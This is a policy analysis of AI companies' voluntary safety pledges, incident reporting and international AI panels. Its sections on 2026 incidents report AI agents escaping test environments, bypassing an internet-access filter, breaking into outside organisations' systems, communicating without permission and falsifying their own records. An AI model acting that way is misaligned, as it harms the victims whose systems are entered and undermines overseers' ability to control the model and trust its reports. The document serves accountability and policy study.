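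Reputation is a better explanation, though it works partly through the pledge. Without a list of signatories and a deadline, a journalist could not have reported in February 2025 that a company was late. If reputation matters most, we would expect companies to keep the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the others. The low scores for protecting model weights are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence. A company that fully kept a promise in secret would still get a low score.

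Companies may also have published safety frameworks because they expected laws to require them. EU ministers gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul pledge. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can now show that they comply with the act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Neither the code nor the Californian law was finished in February 2025, but a company could reasonably prefer to write its own framework early and show legislators what a workable one looked like.

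Expected laws don't fully explain which companies published. Mistral AI, a French company, could expect to deal with the EU's rules sooner than most but has not published, while Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates have. The deadline, reputation and expected laws probably all contributed, and the deadline probably determined when companies published.

By autumn 2026 the threat of American federal law was weaker. In August, leading developers met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). When the White House unveiled its accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive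 order and industry accord*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a light approach that came amid mounting calls for regulation. Companies may therefore have signed partly to make a law less likely, although they also wrote in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

### What changes when a pledge becomes law

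Under the Californian law, a developer that breaks the promises in its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, that is less than an hour's revenue. The head start from releasing a frontier model first is probably worth far more, so the fine alone would rarely deter a developer in a hurry. It may still deter developers because of the publicity, or if a court counts many violations.

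Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose one developer writes that outsiders "will" test every new model for two weeks, and another writes that outsiders "may" test its models where appropriate. The first developer breaks the law if it allows only ten days of testing, while the second can legally allow none. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises therefore gives them a reason to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

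Both sets of rules require some minimum content. Developers in California must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risks. The European code requires those thresholds to be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can already do. These requirements would rule out a framework with no thresholds, but they let the company decide where to set most of them. The main difference from Seoul is that companies such as the six missing signatories can no longer ignore the request if the laws apply to them.

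### Publishing a framework and obeying it

xAI's framework shows how little a published threshold may constrain a company. The company's draft of February 2025 had specific limits on what a model could do before extra measures applied. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber-attacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August it published the final framework, without those thresholds. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

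xAI's final text weakened other parts of the draft besides the thresholds. In February the company had promised to let outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. xAI could reasonably argue that a draft is not a commitment and that the first thresholds were badly chosen. But it gave no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or merely wanted more freedom.

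Google DeepMind loosened its framework too. The second version gave a numerical example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but the third refers only to a substantial acceleration. Google DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add beyond the risk from models competitors had already released.

That permission is defensible, because withholding a model that helps people write malware protects nobody if a rival already sells a similar one. But every developer can reason the same way, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10 per cent more risk than the other's latest model carries. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

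### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic presented its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

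The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace for everyone. This is another case of the race dilemma, in which a developer that promises to delay regardless of what its rivals do may end up with the worst outcome. The new policy instead relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which a company can produce without falling behind.

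Stelling and colleagues object to policies of this kind in general, because standards can fall across the industry if developers judge their own risks by what competitors do. The new condition also frees Anthropic from its pledge when it is level with its rivals, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. The news site Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

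Anthropic's argument is a strong account of what one company can achieve alone, but a much less convincing defence of the earlier pledge. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made a promise that would require some sacrifice. Rivals and legislators who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic would keep it only until that sacrifice became large.

Whether the revision breaks the Seoul pledge is debatable. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, with giving extensive reasons. But the signatories also promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. Anthropic could avoid the conflict by setting its thresholds differently, but nobody has the authority to decide whether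 that would be good enough.

### Companies that stopped anyway

In the summer after Anthropic's revision, Anthropic and OpenAI both suspended some of their work, although no law required them to. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the final, release-oriented training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems during tests, halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

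OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training bypassed the filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. This time the company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

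These pauses are evidence that companies can sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily despite competition, since a company that shelves a finished model gives up sales and lets its rivals catch up. But the pauses mostly followed incidents. The Seoul signatories promised to stop before a risk became intolerable, and a company that stops after its agents have broken into someone else's computers has stopped too late to keep the spirit of that promise.

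In one case, a company's action matched a rule it had written in advance. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cyber-attacks, and it paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI still decided for itself what the model could do and when the controls were strong enough. It began releasing Astra about four weeks later.

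Fear of the law may have played a part even here. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline within hours, so every American developer knew what the government could do after an incident. Incidents can also give a company its own reasons for caution, since an agent that escapes its test environment may next damage the company that built it, or expose it to lawsuits and lost customers. If developers fear such losses enough, the race becomes a coordination problem, and they can hold back without the threat of a penalty.

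Anthropic suspended work six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company can stop without having promised to. A pledge would be more useful when a danger is clear to outside evaluators but has not yet embarrassed or hurt the company. The 2026 pauses provide little evidence about what companies would do in that situation.

### The accord's first deadlines

On 3 December 2026, members of the White House's AI task force met the companies that had signed the accord and set dates for some of its measures, according to CNA (2026). The next day, King Charles III and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia presented the ten Dumfries House Principles, which call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", ABC News reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system,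 according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

| Date | What the accord's signatories agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The auditor's name, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Whether each company has announced one |
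| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the standards are public and what they rule out |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, and who sits on it |

The companies can meet the first deadline without changing much. They choose the auditor, and the White House statement does not commit them to publish what the auditor finds. A week of interviews with managers would satisfy the wording as well as a three-month audit inside the company with access to unreleased models and training records. "Minimum internal standards" could likewise mean a serious rule about when to disconnect an agent from the internet, or a short statement of good intentions.

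All six signatories have published a safety framework, though Nvidia was late and xAI had only a draft at the deadline. They will therefore probably name an auditor and produce a document. A missed date would be a bad sign, since the tasks are easy and the companies agreed to the dates. To learn whether the accord constrains anyone, outsiders would need to see an auditor find a failed control and the company repair it or delay a model as a result.

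## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: reporting without a duty to report

Between April and July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations, mostly while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Some test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and in others the agents exploited flaws to get online. Most of the victims seem not to have noticed, so they depended on the developer to search its own records and tell them.

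These are the four main cases. Meta has disclosed similar break-ins, and OpenAI has disclosed several more.

| Case | Break-in | Developer found out | Notice to the victim | Notice to the public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face, before OpenAI linked it to its own agents |
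| OpenAI agent, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister told the public |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | Probably July | 18 September | The testing company Irregular told Google, and the Wall Street Journal told the public |

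The Hugging Face dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Most of the Medicare dates come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. Anthropic gave its own dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The Gemini dates are the least certain. Irregular told Google in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* puts Google's public confirmation on a Friday, which was 18 September. The date for when the victims heard is based on Irregular's statement that it informed them in July, which BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports.

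### How long the victims waited

The delays below are in days from the start of each break-in. The delays for Anthropic and Gemini are ranges because only the month of each break-in is public. Anthropic's row covers its earliest case.

| Case | Until the developer found out | From then until notice to the victim | Total until notice to the victim | Total until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
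| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Medicare | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 83 | 97 |
| Anthropic | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Gemini | About 50–90 | Unclear | About 30–90 | 110–140 |

Some reports give the interval for Medicare as 84 days because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. If the team noticed it earlier, the company waited longer than 29 days to report it.

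In the Anthropic case, almost all of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. Even in the Medicare case, where OpenAI was slow to report, it probably took longer to find the break-in than to report it by email afterwards. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a reporting rule would have helped these victims much less than having someone read the test records at the time.

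OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), even though the nine days for Hugging Face look short. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software. It took the server offline, told the software's maker about the flaw, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. A warning about what the agents had done could have helped other developers, who were running similar tests at the time.

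### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, which Anthropic says prompted the search. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems. Neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-in. No law required the search, and without OpenAI's disclosure Anthropic might have started much later. This is the best evidence from 2026 that voluntary reporting can work.

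OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in the evidence, so it might have named OpenAI anyway. In the Medicare case, where the victim had noticed nothing, OpenAI took at least four weeks to report it. The difference fits the idea that companies report faster when they are likely to be caught. But Anthropic told unsuspecting victims within three days, so the risk of getting caught can't be the whole explanation.

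Google told the three companies and federal authorities about the Gemini break-ins but did not tell the public. It thought public disclosure was unwarranted because the break-ins had not harmed the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Gulf News reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find weaknesses and report them to the owner. But the three companies had not invited anyone to look for weaknesses, as companies that run bug bounties do.

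Publishing a break-in can also help prevent similar ones at other companies, so harm to the victim should not be the only reason to publish. Irregular ran tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a mistake in its test environments could affect all four. In both an Anthropic test and a Gemini test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. If someone had noticed and reported the Anthropic break-in in April, Irregular might have fixed its tests before Gemini's break-ins in May.

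### Where the safety institutes stood

The Network's founding text leaves out incident reports, though its members may have made informal arrangements for them. Any such arrangements did not get news of the Medicare break-in quickly to the AI Safety Institute of Australia, a Network member. The institute and the prime minister's office both heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email.

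OpenAI had emailed an address that the Medicare agency uses for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September and had its first technical call with OpenAI a week later, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

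This part of the problem is a coordination problem that would be easy to fix without legal powers, because a company that has decided to report gains nothing by writing to the wrong address. Each government could name one office that answers at any hour, and the Network could keep the list. But a contact list wouldn't have made OpenAI write in August.

Britain's institute also had an incident, during a test that gave agents a hacking task on a simulated network and live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122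 runs, and some had targeted real people. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

The institute told the public about the incident on 4 August, one week after noticing it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident showed that outside evaluators can cause the same kind of accident as developers, so a reporting duty that covered only developers would miss some of the risk.

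The dates also show how a fast warning system might have helped. On 24 July Anthropic identified a case in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a hacking test. The British runs began the next day. Anthropic informed Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July, and its account does not mention a warning to any institute. If it had warned the British institute on 24 July, the evaluators could have tightened their instructions or disabled internet access before they started. They might have gone ahead anyway, since OpenAI's disclosure three days earlier had already given them some reason for caution.

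The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September and labelled as AI-generated. A monitor that collects published incidents can help people count and compare them, but it can't warn a victim before the developer discloses the incident.

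### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face break-in. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the reviewers checked contained small falsifications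 by the agents. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found these falsifications from public information, and they mean that investigators of future incidents can't simply trust the records.

OpenAI also accepted some criticism. When the reviewers noted in a draft that their data were incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them a larger set. Even so, the three reviewers had too many long transcripts to read, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

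OpenAI decided what the review covered. It excluded the warning signs in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the reviewers had examined only a short period. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

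The reviewers acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, which a severe report might do, had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but readers can't tell what reviewers with a legal right of access would have written differently.

METR later said that a full investigation would need much more access. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would come closer to this standard by including all the transcripts and some use of the models.

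### What aviation and cyber-security law require

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compared the reporting of AI incidents to the independent investigation of air accidents, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. Aviation investigators usually have a legal right to evidence and can publish their findings without the airline's approval. Aviation also has rules for reporting smaller mistakes, and cyber-security law has its own reporting deadlines.

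| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and their organisations | 72 hours after learning of the event, for the individual and then for the organisation | States and employers generally may not punish honest mistakes; gross negligence and crimes are exceptions |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | 10 days, to qualify for protection | NASA removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintended violations |
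| EU cyber-security (NIS2 directive) | Operators of important services, such as energy and health care | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72, a final report a month later | Reporting does not by itself increase liability |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier AI | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Reports are exempt from public records requests |

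The Californian law already applied to frontier developers in 2026, but it defines a reportable incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the copying of some medical statistics would probably not count. One of its categories covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, and might apply to the agents that falsified their records. In Europe, the AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it too defines mostly by harm. Aviation rules go further and cover events that could have caused an accident but did not. Under a similar rule, OpenAI might have had to report the takeover of its server on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face.

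Most cyber-security laws would also put the duty to report on the wrong party here. The NIS2 directive requires the operator of the affected service to report, which doesn't help when the operator hasn't noticed the break-in. For AI agents, the duty would have to fall on whoever runs the agent and holds its records.

If a law had required developers to notify victims within 72 hours of discovering a break-in, Hugging Face would have heard no sooner. Anthropic would roughly have complied, since it found its cases on a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday. The Medicare agency would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days sooner, but it would still have waited 57 days. To shorten that wait further, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents. Without that requirement, a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to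 look for break-ins.

Deadlines don't guarantee speed either. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* calls slow disclosure "the bane of mandatory notification schemes". In that case, a New South Wales government authority took over six months in 2025 to disclose the upload, and said it had needed the time to review every row of the spreadsheet.

### Whether reporting should stay voluntary

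Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to companies' frankness. OpenAI described the warnings it missed in a 37-page report, and Anthropic published embarrassing details about how its models had reasoned. A company under a legal duty might provide only the minimum, as with access to unreleased models. But aviation authorities get frank reports by protecting people who admit honest mistakes, and in aviation the EU combines that protection with a duty to report. Voluntary reporting also leaves out companies that choose to say little, as Google did until a newspaper asked.

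Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle. Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, and the government's task force is considering whether OpenAI's agent broke the law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). A company that finds an old break-in might therefore risk prosecution by reporting it.

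Suppose that reporting a break-in costs a developer $R$ in fines, lawsuits and reputation. Staying silent costs it $S$ if the truth comes out later, which happens with probability $q$. If it cares only about these costs, it reports when

$$R < qS.$$

Legal protection for companies that report lowers $R$, and a penalty for concealment raises $S$. Outside researchers can raise $q$. For example, Diario TI reported that the research organisation Transluce found three more episodes in which agents had probed websites for weaknesses, and linked two of them to OpenAI. Transluce saw no sign that the agents had got in.

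Protection for companies that report needs limits, or a developer could excuse any amount of carelessness by reporting promptly. Lawmakers could stop regulators from using the report itself against the company while leaving victims free to sue over the damage. They could also withdraw protection from a company that ignored earlier alarms. Under that rule, OpenAI might have lost its protection in the Hugging Face case. That would be harsh on a company that published those alarms itself, but it would give the next company a strong reason to act on alarms.

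Publishing the details before the victim has repaired the flaw could also help attackers, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay confidentially telling the victim or a government office. The Medicare agency, for example, could not repair the flaw because it did not know about it.

Companies also want time to establish the facts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave an Australian parliamentary inquiry this reason for the Medicare delay, but added that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The staged deadlines in EU cyber-security law address this concern by allowing the first warning to be short and incomplete.

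The number of incidents may be a harder problem. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents, and was using around 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for more incidents. If every failed password guess required a report, officials would have trouble finding the serious cases. A law could require individual reports only when an agent enters an outside system or escapes its test environment, and monthly totals for all other incidents.

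Kwon also agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. The simple inequality would not predict that report unless OpenAI expected a leak or cared about more than the costs. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. The company has a commercial reason to welcome it, because a developer that reports alone can look more dangerous than a rival that has had as many incidents and kept quiet.

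## Scientific reports and capacity building for countries without frontier developers

After an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia's parliament could question the company in public. Many poorer countries would struggle even to investigate such a break-in. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*. There are about three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, so each has, on average, more than 20 times as many teams.

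Governments have offered countries without frontier developers reports in which scientists summarise the evidence on AI for everyone, and capacity-building programmes that provide skills, computing power and tests. These reports and programmes do not give anyone power over a developer.

### Two groups of scientists

Britain led 28 countries and the EU in launching the International AI Safety Report in 2023, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work. The 96 experts who contributed to the 2025 edition included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The experts, not the governments, had the final say over the text. The second edition came out in February 2026.

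The UN has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its rules. The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The first panel has members from 37 countries, eight of them African. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

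The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. UN staff support it within existing resources, and the rest of its support comes from voluntary contributions, which must be public. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the donors so far as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

The panel wrote that report in about three months, between its first meeting in March 2026 and publication on 1 July. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Three people from the UN's university helped with drafting and answered to the panel on the content. Members had to agree broadly with the findings but not with every point. The report is fairly described as "preliminary" because the panel described wider consultation with outside experts as a later step.

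| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | 28 countries and the EU, led by Britain | The UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Risks of advanced AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| What governments do | Nominate an advisory panel | Appoint all the members |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Latest report | February 2026 | July 2026, with the next due for a UN meeting in May 2027 |

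Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. Independent scientists would write a quick, technical report on advanced AI. The UN would produce a slower one with governments deeply involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve each summary line by line. This process is tedious, but governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence they have approved. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN report by scientists alone might say less about the gravest risks and still lack that political support.

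The UN chose something close to the version they warned against, a panel that covers farming, child safety, jobs and languages as well as loss of control over AI. Despite this broad scope, Ressa warned reporters that experts could not promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

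Political support is weaker. When the Assembly appointed the members, an American representative objected to the "nontransparent way" they were chosen and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", Inquirer reported. The panel has no authority, so the objection to ceding it makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The United States still sent a White House adviser to the July UN meeting on the report.

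### Advice without recommendations

The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments that disagree about regulation can then at least start from the same facts.

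The restriction leads to some odd omissions. For example, the panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that without rigorous outside assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Many readers will conclude that someone should require developers to provide access, but the panel can't say so.

The panel called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and wrote that the Secretary-General's proposed fund for AI "may help". Both preferences are reasonable, but they would also expand the role of the UN, which supports the panel. Tanner and colleagues list a critique titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*.

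The panel also works only with existing research. It does not test models, so if a company keeps a dangerous result to itself, the panel has no way of finding out.

Annual reports are also slow for this subject. The panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the first report and the meeting for which the second is due. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on particular subjects between annual reports.

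### Who uses the reports

The UN panel is the clearest user of the International AI Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition on developers' goodwill and on the "evidence dilemma": governments may act too late if they wait for good evidence and wrongly if they don't. Tanner and colleagues describe a policy dialogue whose participants saw views on AI risks converging, partly because of the two reports. But the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the UN panel's report draws on the other and Bengio leads both.

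African researchers have also used the 2025 edition. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls it the gold standard in the field and sorts Africa's risks into the report's three categories: malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at a summit in Barbados in November that the UN panel's first report showed safeguards trailing capabilities, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

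These examples show that the reports give researchers and diplomats a shared vocabulary. If a legislator changed a law or a developer changed a release because of the reports, that would be much stronger evidence of influence. Such influence would be hard to trace even if it were common, because both reports summarise other people's research and a careful legislator might cite the original study.

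### Kenya and the case for an African institute

Kenya, the Network's only African member, gained practice in the joint tests and contributed knowledge of Kiswahili that the other members lacked. This knowledge matters because, as the United Nations panel explains, safeguards designed elsewhere may not work against a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and a local language.

Segun and colleagues (2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa, so Kenya had evidently joined a network of institutes without having one by their definition. Only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

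One proposal for Africa includes an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union. Pooling resources makes sense because many African languages cross borders and few countries could afford a full institute. One regional body could also represent dozens of countries in the Network, where Kenya is now the only African member.

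A regional institute would probably find some subjects politically awkward. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear their governments will use facial recognition against opponents. An institute that answers to those governments could test an American chatbot in Shona much more comfortably than it could investigate the police. It would need independent funding, or at least the right to publish without permission.

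### Bridgetown's promises

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called for a common framework with independent oversight, but he and Mottley did not seek a treaty. The summit also produced several plans for building capacity.

According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Guterres also promoted a UN-supported network for AI capacity building, with 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). It is unclear from this count how many of the centres can test a model.

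Funding is much less certain. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of around $3 billion, but the summit's closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Split equally among them, the $3 billion fund would give each about $25 million, or $5 million a year for five years. That is half the American institute's yearly budget and about a sixteenth of the British institute's. The fund would also have to cover much more than safety, since capacity building includes training programmers and buying computers for universities.

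Governments may prefer that broader spending. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the July meeting in Geneva, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. Poorer countries have good reason to fear missing the benefits of AI, but a fund could satisfy them without enabling them to check the models they buy.

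### Checking one model for a health service

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines in English and two local languages. It has reason to be careful, because the UN panel reports that machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

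The country's small safety institute gets the job. The figures here are invented but realistic enough to show where the effort goes. Doctors write 500 questions in English. Translators then put them into the two local languages. At 15 minutes each, the 1,000 translations take 250 hours.

The institute then asks the chatbot every question three times in each language:

$$500 \times 3 \times 3 = 4{,}500 \text{ replies}.$$

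If a question and its reply together use 1,000 tokens, the whole test uses 4.5 million. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $45. An automated grader might cost another $45.

People have to check the grader, especially in the local languages. Two reviewers each read 300 replies per language at five minutes a reply, which takes 150 hours. Translation brings the total to 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person, while the computing costs less than $100.

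| What the institute needs | In this example | Can a network supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method and software | A test plan, a program to run it, a grader | Yes, and much of it is already public |
| Engineers | Two people for a few months | Partly, through training and loans of staff |
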